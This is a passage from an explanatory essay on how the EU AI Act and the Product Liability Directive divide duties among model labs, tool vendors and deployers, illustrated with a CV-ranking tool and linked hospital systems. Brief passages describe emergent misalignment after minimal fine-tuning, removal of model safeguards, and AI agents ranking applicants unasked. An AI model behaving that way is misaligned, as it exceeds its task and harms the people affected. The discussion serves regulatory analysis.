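When a law covers a product, legislators have to decide which duties each company along the value chain has. The company that gets a duty may not have the information it needs to carry it out. For example, the vendor of the CV-ranking tool is responsible for the effects of training data that only the laboratory has seen.

### Four principles and where they conflict

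Legislators could give responsibility to whoever controls the risk, whoever knows most about it, whoever can prevent it most cheaply, or whoever profits from the activity. The third option comes largely from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

Suppose the laboratory's model marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, which mostly hurts people who took time off to raise children. All three companies have some control over this. The laboratory can retrain the model, the vendor can instruct it to ignore gaps, and the retailer can have its recruiters read more CVs. They also have different information. The laboratory knows what the model learned from, the vendor knows how the tool turns CVs into a ranking, and only the retailer finds out which hires are good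 at the job.

The cheapest remedy depends on whose costs are counted. In an invented example, correcting the model would cost the laboratory €300,000, while working around the fault would cost 200 vendors €10,000 each, or €2 million in total. But if the retailer were concerned only with its own vacancy, it could have a recruiter read 20 random CVs from the 380 that nobody opens, which would take an hour at three minutes each. If 38 of those 380 applicants deserved an interview, the sample would have an almost 90% chance of including at least one of them. That would reveal a problem whatever its cause, though it wouldn't fix the ranking for anyone else.

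The profit principle favours stricter duties for the largest companies. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes concern in the literature about a few big technology firms capturing most of the value from AI. But the laboratory that built a model might earn only a few euros when the model is used to rank 400 CVs, and might not know that anyone uses it for hiring.

No single principle is enough to divide the duties. It seems best to give each duty to the company that controls the relevant decision, and to require the companies with relevant knowledge to share it. The AI Act roughly does this, but sharing is difficult when companies don't know who else is in the chain. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what each company can see its "accountability horizon". The retailer knows the vendor but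 may not know about the laboratory, which can see a customer account but not the applicants. The outcome depends on what all these companies do together, so a regulator who examines only one of them may find nothing wrong.

### Seven ways to split the work

*Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) describes seven ways companies build and supply AI, and identifies who would be the provider in each. It covers the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, which had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped fund the study.

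| Configuration | Example | Provider under the 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system for its own use | A warehouse firm's software for allocating tasks to staff | That company |
| A contractor builds a system to order | Fraud detection inside a bank's software | The client |
| A developer sells access through an app or an API, a connection between programs | Commercial facial recognition | The developer |
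| A vendor sells AI code and the customer adds the training data | Software that US colleges use to set tuition prices | Probably the vendor, but possibly the customer |
| A vendor sells a product that keeps learning from the customer's data | Warehouse robot arms | The vendor, unless the learning changes the system substantially |
| One developer trains a system and another fine-tunes it | A general chatbot retrained on insurance information | The second if only its version is high-risk, otherwise the first and perhaps both |
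| A company combines several developers' systems | Exam invigilation software that analyses video, sound and typing | The company that combines them |

The tuition software shows most clearly why a single provider may not be enough. The vendor never sees the data a college controls, and the college can't properly inspect the vendor's code, so neither can fully assess the finished system alone. Engler and Renda therefore concluded that real compliance might require both to take part.

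A developer that builds a system to a client's order, instead of selling it as a product, avoids the provider's duties. The client takes on those duties for a system it may not understand. The final Act still allows this, although the client can now demand a written agreement on the help it needs.

In the CV case, the vendor uses the laboratory's model through an API and sells access to its own tool. Engler and Renda wanted the Act to discourage this arrangement for high-risk systems because the provider cannot fully observe or control the model inside its product. EU legislators instead allowed it and gave the model's maker some duties.

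### What the laboratory owes

Article 53 requires the laboratory to give documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their systems. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53*, the documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model can do, its acceptable uses, its architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

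From this, the vendor could learn that the model accepts long CVs and was trained mostly on web pages. It might not learn how the model treats career gaps, because Annex XII does not require the results of bias tests. The laboratory must write a fuller file on its testing process and evaluation results, but it must share that file only with the AI Office and national authorities, on request. Regulators can therefore learn more about the model than the vendor can, even though the vendor has to make the hiring tool safe.

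The laboratory must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. These two duties apply even to open-source models. The laboratory does not have to write the two sets of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

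### What the vendor owes

The vendor has by far the longest list of duties, because it decides what the tool is for and can change how it works. Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes the vendor responsible for meeting all the technical requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. The vendor must also put its name and contact details on the product, run a quality management system, and keep its technical documentation for ten years.

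Before selling the tool, the vendor must also complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the tool complies, add the CE mark and register the tool in the EU database. Afterwards it must monitor the tool's performance, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw the tool if it breaks the rules. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, unless the tool is covered by the exemption for systems already on sale.

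The vendor can meet some of these duties by itself. For example, it can run test CVs through the finished tool to measure whether the ranking treats men and women differently. It has more trouble explaining why a difference appears or promising that the next version of the laboratory's model won't bring it back.

### What the retailer owes

The retailer's duties concern how it uses the tool. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

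The retailer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Before it uses such a system on its own staff, for instance to choose whom to promote, it must inform the affected staff and their representatives. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the tool and inform the vendor or distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority.

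Article 26 doesn't plainly forbid the retailer's recruiters from reading only the top 20 CVs. A regulator could argue that this isn't real oversight, but the vendor can settle the matter more easily. If it includes an instruction to read a random sample of low-ranked CVs for every vacancy, the retailer is legally required to follow it. However, a vendor that competes on saving time may leave that instruction out.

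Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, this duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary retailer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* links public services to tasks in areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing. A private hospital that bought the same CV tool to hire cleaners would therefore probably have to complete the assessment, because its duty depends on what kind of organisation it is.

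The hospital would have to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, and which specific harms they face. It would also have to explain how people will oversee the tool and what happens if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. It would then notify the authority of the results. If an impact assessment under data protection law already covers some of this, the hospital would only need to add what is missing.

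On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, which its AI Office wrote with input from the EU's fundamental rights agency. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final template, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

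An applicant rejected by the retailer could suffer the same harm as one rejected by the hospital. The retailer will still normally need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, because the tool evaluates people systematically and the results significantly affect them. The assessment must cover the risks to applicants' rights and freedoms, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires the retailer to draw on the information the vendor supplies with the tool. But the retailer doesn't have to use the Commission's template or routinely send the assessment's results to an authority, so a regulator is less likely to notice a poor assessment.

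### What the companies must put in writing

Article 25(4) addresses the gap between the vendor's duties and its knowledge. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists AI models among those parts, so the requirement clearly covers the laboratory. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements.

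Companies that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement, unless they are offering a general-purpose model. If the vendor downloads an open general-purpose model without systemic risk, Article 53 doesn't require the model's developer to give it documentation, yet Article 25(4) still seems to require a written agreement between them. A developer whose model has a million downloads can't negotiate with every user. A licence with a good technical description attached might meet this requirement, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

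*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, is the most detailed attempt to make Article 25(4) workable. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series it belongs to. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents, but all three have a commercial interest in how far the duty reaches, and Microsoft sells both cloud services and access to models.

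### How information passes through intermediaries

Suppose the vendor buys a general office assistant from a platform company that built it on the laboratory's model. The laboratory could send information directly to the vendor under a separate agreement, or send it through the platform company.

The wording of Article 25(4) suggests direct agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and each of its suppliers, because it mentions only those parties. Schnurr prefers a chain of agreements, in which each company contracts with its immediate suppliers, because the provider may not know who all the suppliers are, and a supplier may not know that its product has ended up in a hiring tool. He finds some support in recital 88 of the Act, which refers to parts that the provider itself incorporates into its system.

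Passing information along the chain also takes far fewer contracts than direct agreements between each vendor and all its suppliers. Suppose 200 vendors of high-risk tools each used a platform that combined six companies' models. With direct agreements, each vendor would need seven contracts, one with the platform company and six with the model makers, for a total of 1,400. If information passed along the chain, the platform company would need one contract with each vendor and each model maker, for a total of 206.

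Every intermediary can delay, simplify or withhold the information it receives. Article 25(4) barely addresses contracts further up the chain, so it may not give the platform company a right to demand the information the vendor needs. Schnurr acknowledges this gap and asks for official guidance. Unless every company in the chain has a firm duty to share information, the vendor's contract with the platform company may entitle it to information that the platform company can't get.

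### Who counts as a supplier, and what they must share

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. A supplier could opt out by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in its terms, unless it marketed its product for such uses or knew about one and accepted it. Without these limits, he argues, rules for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary digital services. For example, an online search company may not know that a hiring tool has sent it a query. This problem grows when AI agents choose their own tools.

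This is sensible for the search company but more doubtful for a laboratory whose model provides most of the hiring tool's functionality. Under Article 25(2), a system's original provider can refuse to cooperate if someone else makes the system high-risk after the provider clearly prohibited that change. Article 25(4) has no such exception. If regulators added one, large laboratories could prohibit every high-risk use in their standard terms and offer a more expensive contract to customers who need help with compliance.

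Even a covered supplier doesn't have to answer every question. The information must be necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and the request can't demand more than the generally acknowledged state of the art allows. Schnurr suggests that the more a part influences the system's risk, the more a provider should be able to ask about it. The vendor could then ask the laboratory detailed questions about how its model judges people, but could ask less of the company that hosts the upload page.

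His paper lists information that suppliers could share for each of the provider's duties. Applied to the CV tool, the main items are these:

| The vendor's duty | What the laboratory could share | How the vendor could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The model's intended purpose, known risks, and the tests and safeguards applied | To avoid relying on a safeguard that nobody tested for hiring |
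| Data governance | The type and quality of the data, known gaps, and results of bias checks | To find groups of applicants the model may misjudge |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Average performance, how it varies, known triggers for errors, vulnerabilities and updates | To decide which CVs need extra testing |
| Record-keeping | Whether the laboratory keeps logs, and access to the relevant ones | To reconstruct why an applicant ranked 340th |
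| Monitoring and incident reports | Changes to the model, and incidents in other customers' systems | To pause the tool before the same fault appears in it |

A duty can fall on a company that lacks the relevant information. For example, the vendor has to keep only the logs under its control, but when it uses a model through an API, the laboratory usually holds the records of what happened inside the model.

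Trade secrets limit how much information companies have to share. Article 53 protects them explicitly. The equivalent clause in Article 25 mentions only that article's second and third paragraphs, which don't cover the written agreements. For those, Schnurr relies on recital 88, which states that sharing should not compromise suppliers' intellectual property or trade secrets. He suggests matching the method to the sensitivity of the information. A laboratory could publish general facts on its website, share test results with a customer under a confidentiality agreement, and show its most sensitive material, such as unfixed vulnerabilities, to a regulator or a trusted outside firm that checks it on the customer's behalf.

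The last method looks useful for the CV tool, because the vendor needs to know that the training data passed a competent bias check more than it needs the data itself. The companies could already agree to use an outside firm. Sending the information to a regulator instead would need official guidance, because the supplier owes the information to the provider.

Agreements should also require suppliers to announce important changes without being asked, because a customer can't ask about a model update it has never heard of. Vendors should report problems to the laboratory too, since it may learn of a fault only when several customers complain about it.

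### Contracts and bargaining power

Industry groups generally want duties to follow roles. BSA, a trade association of business software companies, argues in *Best Practices for Information Sharing Along the General Purpose AI Value Chain* (2024) that different organisations in the chain should have different obligations. Schnurr warns that if suppliers find the duty uncertain or excessive, they may refuse to sell to makers of high-risk systems, including medical systems that would benefit patients.

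Critics fear that the most powerful companies will use contracts to shift risk to their customers. For example, the laboratory's standard terms might offer the model "as is", make the customer responsible for all testing, and require it to pay the laboratory's costs if anyone sues. A vendor with ten employees can accept these terms or look for another model, which may come with similar ones. If an authority later finds the tool unfair, it will pursue the vendor, whose duties under Article 16 are the same even if a supplier gave it little information.

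As a remedy, the European Parliament proposed in its 2023 negotiating position on the Act that unfair terms about supplying parts for a high-risk system should not bind a small company or start-up if a supplier had imposed them unilaterally. Legislators left this proposal out of the final text. The remaining protection, as Schnurr reads the Act, is that the parties can't waive the duty in Article 25(4) and their agreement must actually enable the provider to comply.

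He expects competition to help, because vendors will prefer suppliers that support their compliance. But he concedes that unequal power and information may prevent a fair agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may fail just when a serious incident happens. The critics are more convincing about small vendors, which can't easily tell before signing whether a supplier will help in a crisis. Small vendors could cite the AI Office's model terms when negotiating, but a laboratory could still refuse to use them.

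### Who pays when a product injures someone

The AI Act sets rules for companies to prevent harm but doesn't provide compensation for injured people. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, while the 1985 rules still govern older products. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person can't simply rely on the directive against a private company and would depend on that state's existing law.

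The revised directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, so breaking the AI Act could make a company easier to sue.

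One company writes the software that tunes combustion in a household gas boiler, and another builds that software into the boiler. If a fault in the software causes the boiler to produce carbon monoxide and a family suffers €80,000 worth of injuries, the directive lets the family claim the full €80,000 from either company, though not twice. Neither company can use its contract with the other to reduce what the family receives. The company that pays can then try to recover some or all of the money from the other.

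The software company can escape liability if it shows that the defect came from the boiler's design or the boiler maker's instructions. If the software company was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, the boiler maker can agree by contract to give up its right to recover compensation from it. Developers who supply free and open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a manufacturer that builds their code into its product is still liable for any defects the code causes.

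These rules work well for the value chain because the injured person doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. But they do little for the applicant ranked 340th. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and purely financial loss, such as missed wages, don't trigger liability by themselves.

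The applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law and would probably sue the retailer, which may know less than the other companies in the chain about why the model ranked the CV low. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people in this position get evidence about high-risk systems and prove that a company's fault caused their loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, after member states and companies questioned the need for it.

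## When does changing a system make someone else its provider?

So far the vendor has made the CV tool and the retailer has only used it, but customers often adapt the software they buy. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

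The new provider takes on all the duties in Article 16, including the conformity assessment. Once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, a retailer that reconfigures its hiring software could take on duties that legislators designed for software companies. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) warn in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that a company that misjudges its role risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual revenue.

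### A new name or a new purpose

Rebranding is the easiest case to recognise. If a recruitment agency sells the vendor's tool under its own name, the agency becomes the provider even if it doesn't change the code. Hacker and Holweg explain in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the agency should answer for the tool because customers trust it on the strength of the agency's brand. Article 25 preserves contracts that divide the obligations differently, so the vendor could agree to keep doing the technical work. The text doesn't specify whether an authority would have to accept that division.

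A change of purpose is harder to spot because it need not involve any technical change. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes a provider as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the results by hand. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) is less sure that milder uses make a company a provider, such as when recruiters rank candidates themselves but ask a general AI assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills.

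The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat pointing a person to relevant data as a preparatory task, but not making a specific recommendation or evaluation, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A plain summary would therefore probably leave the company a deployer, but asking "which of these five is strongest?" might make it a provider. A recruiter can type that question without telling anyone, so the company could become a provider by accident.

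AI agents make this worse. An agent told to fill a vacancy might start ranking applicants without being asked to. The rule is written for cases where somebody changes the system's purpose, and Schnurr thinks it fits badly when the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour.

### What the first provider still owes

Once someone else becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate closely with the new provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's text, the July 2026 amendment specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. If the retailer became the provider of a modified CV tool, it could ask which kinds of CV the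 tool misreads and request a test environment for its own data.

The CV tool's vendor probably can't use the exception for providers that clearly ruled out high-risk changes, since its tool is already high-risk. But if the maker of a general office assistant rules out such changes, a customer that uses the assistant for hiring becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the exception frees the maker from helping that customer comply. This is harsh on the customer but defensible, because the maker never agreed to the use. Schnurr considers it unresolved whether the separate duty to make written agreements with suppliers still entitles the customer to some help.

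He also finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider. As the new provider, the company must register the system in the EU database, but the original provider would have to look there to learn of the change. Until it did, it might keep sending updates to a system that now does a different job.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change made after a system goes on sale or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. If the original provider made the change, it remains the provider but must repeat the assessment.

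The idea comes from EU product law. The Commission's "Blue Guide" of 2022, a non-binding handbook on product rules, treats a modified product as new when three conditions hold:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased
- someone makes the product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

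Converting a household boiler to burn a different gas could easily meet this test, while replacing a worn burner with an identical one is maintenance. Under the guide, companies can also treat software updates as maintenance if the updates don't affect compliance. Companies that modify a product don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't change.

The Act's wording differs slightly from the guide's. Read literally, an update that makes the CV tool fairer "affects" compliance, although it creates no new hazard and lowers the risk. Authorities would do better to follow the guide's older test, because the literal reading could lead vendors to leave a known bias in place to avoid paperwork. Schnurr similarly wants routine updates to stay outside the rule.

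### Why the first assessment decides so much

Because the definition excludes planned changes, a provider can widen the range of permitted updates by including them in its first conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation.

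Suppose the vendor's plan allows yearly retraining as long as the tool shortlists men and women with equivalent test CVs at rates within three percentage points of each other. If a retrained version has a five-point gap, it falls outside the plan, and the vendor has to check whether the tool still meets the requirements.

The plan also has to specify which version each update is compared against. If it only limited each update to widening the gap by two points, five updates of 1.5 points each would all pass, and the tool would end up with a gap of 7.5 points. To catch this drift, Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though he notes that this would add to the compliance burden. A limit measured against the version in the first assessment would catch much of the same drift and add little to that burden.

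The vendor therefore has what Schnurr calls a strategic choice. If it assesses the tool only for entry-level shop jobs, it saves on testing, but customers who use the tool more widely may become providers. If it assesses the tool for every kind of job, promotions and retraining, it pays more at the start and keeps the responsibility. A plan can't cover everything, because the vendor has to assess the changes it lists, and nobody can assess "any future improvement". A small vendor has an obvious reason to choose the narrow assessment, which leaves the expensive work to customers who know less about the tool.

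### Five changes to the retailer's tool

Schnurr discusses a case much like the running example, in which a retailer buys a tool that its provider assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail roles.

In the main scenario, the retailer's HR department also starts using the tool to choose existing staff for promotion. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the original model was not trained or validated on, and adds a feature that recommends candidates from video recordings. The retailer fairly clearly becomes the provider, unless the vendor foresaw the change in its assessment. Recruitment and promotion are distinct uses on the high-risk list, and Schnurr thinks one can assume that a move between listed uses is substantial. The outcome would be less clear if the retailer added only the video feature for outside candidates, because it would depend on how far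 the feature affected compliance.

The retailer might instead use the tool only on outside candidates, but for every job it advertises, including accountants and warehouse managers. This is still the same listed use, and the Act doesn't state how large an expansion within one listed use must be to count as substantial. However, the definition refers to the purpose that the provider assessed, and tests on applicants for shop jobs are weak evidence of how well the tool ranks accountants. This expansion is therefore probably substantial. Even if it isn't, the retailer would break its duty as a deployer if the vendor's instructions limited the tool to entry-level roles.

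Retraining the tool on the latest twelve months of applications can shift its performance across demographic groups, even if the retraining looks like maintenance. If the vendor planned the retraining and the results stay within the vendor's limits, the retailer remains a deployer. If the vendor did not plan it, whether the retailer becomes the provider depends on how much a shift must "affect" compliance, and the Act gives no figure.

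The HR department could also change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. This would leave the code and training data unchanged, but raising the weight on unbroken employment from 5% to 40% could push many parents down the list. The vendor can argue that it foresaw only sensible settings, and the retailer can reply that the vendor planned for every setting the page allows. Neither argument is clearly right. The vendor could avoid the dispute by blocking any combination of weights outside the range it tested.

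Finally, the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The retailer has modified nothing, so it stays a deployer and the vendor stays the provider. Whether the vendor needs a new conformity assessment again depends on its original plan. If the vendor's supplier releases a new model every few months, the vendor can hardly foresee how each one will evaluate CVs, but it can commit in advance to the tests that every replacement must pass.

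The vendor may want to try the new model on some applicants before switching everyone over. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such testing for high-risk systems, subject to a testing plan, registration, oversight by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr points out that a trial inside a live service could count either as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. Sending 5% of applicants to the new model without asking them therefore seems risky for the vendor, even if it would be a normal experiment for an online shop.

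### Modified general-purpose models

Article 25(1) covers AI systems, but the Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the resulting model. The European Commission addressed this in its 2025 guidelines. Under these guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

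The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that retrained all the parameters would reach it after five trillion tokens. If the CV tool's vendor fine-tuned the model on a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold. The vendor would still be the provider of a high-risk system, because that role depends on the hiring tool and not on how the vendor made the model.

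The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore cover companies that adapt large models but miss those that make equally deep changes to small ones.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead fixed at one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If the vendor knew that the model had 70 billion parameters but had no idea how much data the laboratory had used, its threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It would reach that after 79 billion tokens instead of five trillion. A laboratory that keeps its training compute secret can therefore lower the threshold for its customers, in this example by a factor of 63.

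A modifier that crosses the threshold has limited duties if the original model had no systemic risk. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary only need to cover the data it added. If the original model did have systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk, on the grounds that the original provider could not have foreseen so large a change.

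A model can also cross the 10^25 FLOP line in steps. For example, one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg explain that the consultation draft would have covered this case, because it counted the combined compute when a modification first took a model over the line. The final guidelines contain no such rule in their section on modifiers, so the Commission would have to rely on the general test of significant change or designate the model.

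### Cheap changes with large effects

Compute measures how much a company trained a model, but a little training can change the model's behaviour a great deal. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which minimal fine-tuning made a model misbehave in ways unrelated to the new data, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP, or one millionth of the threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives removing safeguards as an example of a change that takes too little compute for a compute rule to catch, and adds that a company could stop training just below the threshold.

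Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech and releases it as a chatbot. Nobody would have to assess the new risk, because the chatbot isn't on the high-risk list, the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning, and the organisation used too little compute to count as a provider under the one-third rule.

One proposal would keep the compute threshold but add a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what could go wrong. Whoever modifies a system could become its provider under either test. The scan would also cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a store of documents. Connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might raise concern, though an ordinary company archive normally would not.

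This proposal addresses the danger more directly, but it relies on whoever modifies the model to find risks that would then cost them money. It also gives up much of the certainty that makes a numerical rule attractive to small firms. The Commission's general test already leaves some room to act, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and removing the safeguards from a powerful model could significantly change its systemic risk. A published list of suspect changes, with the removal of safeguards at the top, might achieve most of what the scan would and be much easier to enforce.

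For now, the rule affects hardly anyone. The European Commission expected few modifications to meet it in 2025 and described it as mainly forward-looking. Companies that build on other firms' models have mostly concluded that they are not model providers. Endal and colleagues describe an IT firm that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under a new name. The firm changed only the instructions and the documents the chatbots could consult, and decided that the model duties did not apply to it. Hacker and Holweg would treat a company that put its own brand on the model itself as the model's provider, by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems. The guidelines give little support for this, since a new name does not change what a model can do.

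Endal and colleagues also report that Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform builds AI agents for banks and insurers, obtained a legal opinion and regards itself as a distributor in most of its deployments. It doesn't alter the underlying language models, and it excludes high-risk uses. That may well exempt it from the duties for model providers, but "distributor" seems to understate the role of a company that adds its own functions to other firms' products and sells the result as a platform.

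### The guidelines that have not appeared

The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 25 and on substantial modification, under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96*. Its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both as planned. Neither appears to be out as of early December 2026, although the Commission has published guidelines on banned practices, transparency and general-purpose models.

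Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count, and he points to two models. EU guidance on medical devices uses examples and a flowchart to sort software changes. In draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, the test is whether an update creates risks that were not anticipated in the original assessment. Vendors need such lists well before December 2027 because they have to decide which future changes to plan for while preparing their first conformity assessments.

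## How can a regulator assess risks that arise from connections between systems and companies?

The rules on modification compare a system with its earlier version. This comparison can miss a change in one system that causes harm through another. It also doesn't help much with AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions and may connect to tools that nobody chose in advance. And it can't show that hundreds of companies depend on the same model.

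### A hospital with four linked systems

Schnurr imagines a large hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment and performs acceptably by itself. The hospital's information system passes the output of one to the next:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
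- System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and alerts staff if they deteriorate. Its alarm is more sensitive for high-risk patients and less sensitive for low-risk ones, to spare staff from constant false alarms.
- System D uses System C's estimates to help staff allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the vendors of Systems B and C validated their products with the old ratings. If the new version gives a low rating to patients whom the old version rated as high-risk, System C will apply its looser alarm threshold to patients on whom that threshold was never tested. System C can then perform worse even though nobody has changed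 it, and its errors can affect System D's advice on discharges.

In an invented example, the update moves 80 of every 1,000 patients to the looser threshold, and 8 of those 80 deteriorate after surgery. If System C detected 90% of such cases before the update and detects 70% now, the average number it misses rises from 0.8 to 2.4 per 1,000 patients. A hospital that operates on 10,000 people a year would miss 16 more cases annually.

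The hospital would struggle to notice this. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate, and System C still detects 90% of the other 42 cases. Its overall detection rate falls from 90% to 86.8%, a difference that could easily be chance with only 50 cases. The update might still do more good than harm, because better ratings could also move some elderly patients to the more sensitive alarm. It is unclear whether any company has to work out the net effect.

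System A's vendor has kept to its plan, and System C's vendor has changed nothing. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. System C's vendor must therefore look for this problem, but it may not know that System A has changed. Schnurr finds that the Act barely covers notices of such changes and leaves it unclear how the vendors and whoever connects their products should divide responsibility.

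A regulator could ask the hospital to map which outputs feed into which systems and to test the whole chain before each update. Running both versions of System A on the records of 1,000 past patients would show that 80 of them change category. The hospital could then replay those patients' vital signs through System C at both thresholds. The test is imperfect because staff responded to the original alarms and may have prevented some patients from getting worse. But it is much easier than waiting for an extra 1.6 missed cases per 1,000 patients to show up in the statistics.

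The hospital seems the right body to organise the test because only it has both the map and the records. It would need the vendor of System A to announce the update and keep the old version available until the test is finished.

### When several systems count as one

Under its draft guidelines on high-risk uses, the European Commission would classify several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A part that would be exempt by itself would lose its exemption if the combination influences key aspects of a high-risk decision.

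Suppose a retailer connects one tool that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with a vacancy, and a third that invites the closest matches to an interview. The first tool might be exempt if the retailer used it alone, because it performs a narrow procedural task. But together the tools decide who gets an interview, so the combination is high-risk. A program that books the interview room could be excluded, because the draft leaves out parts that are separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

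The Commission would apply the same approach to agentic systems whose linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is preparatory, but it doesn't otherwise change the system's risk class, since high-risk systems must have human oversight.

This approach doesn't determine who is the provider of the combination, although a retailer that deliberately connected the three tools would probably be the provider. It also depends on somebody intending the high-risk purpose, so it is hard to apply if an agent told to clear an inbox rejects two job applicants along the way. The rule is in the part of the draft about Annex III, so it doesn't directly settle the hospital case, where medical device law makes systems high-risk.

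### Agents and the gaps between roles

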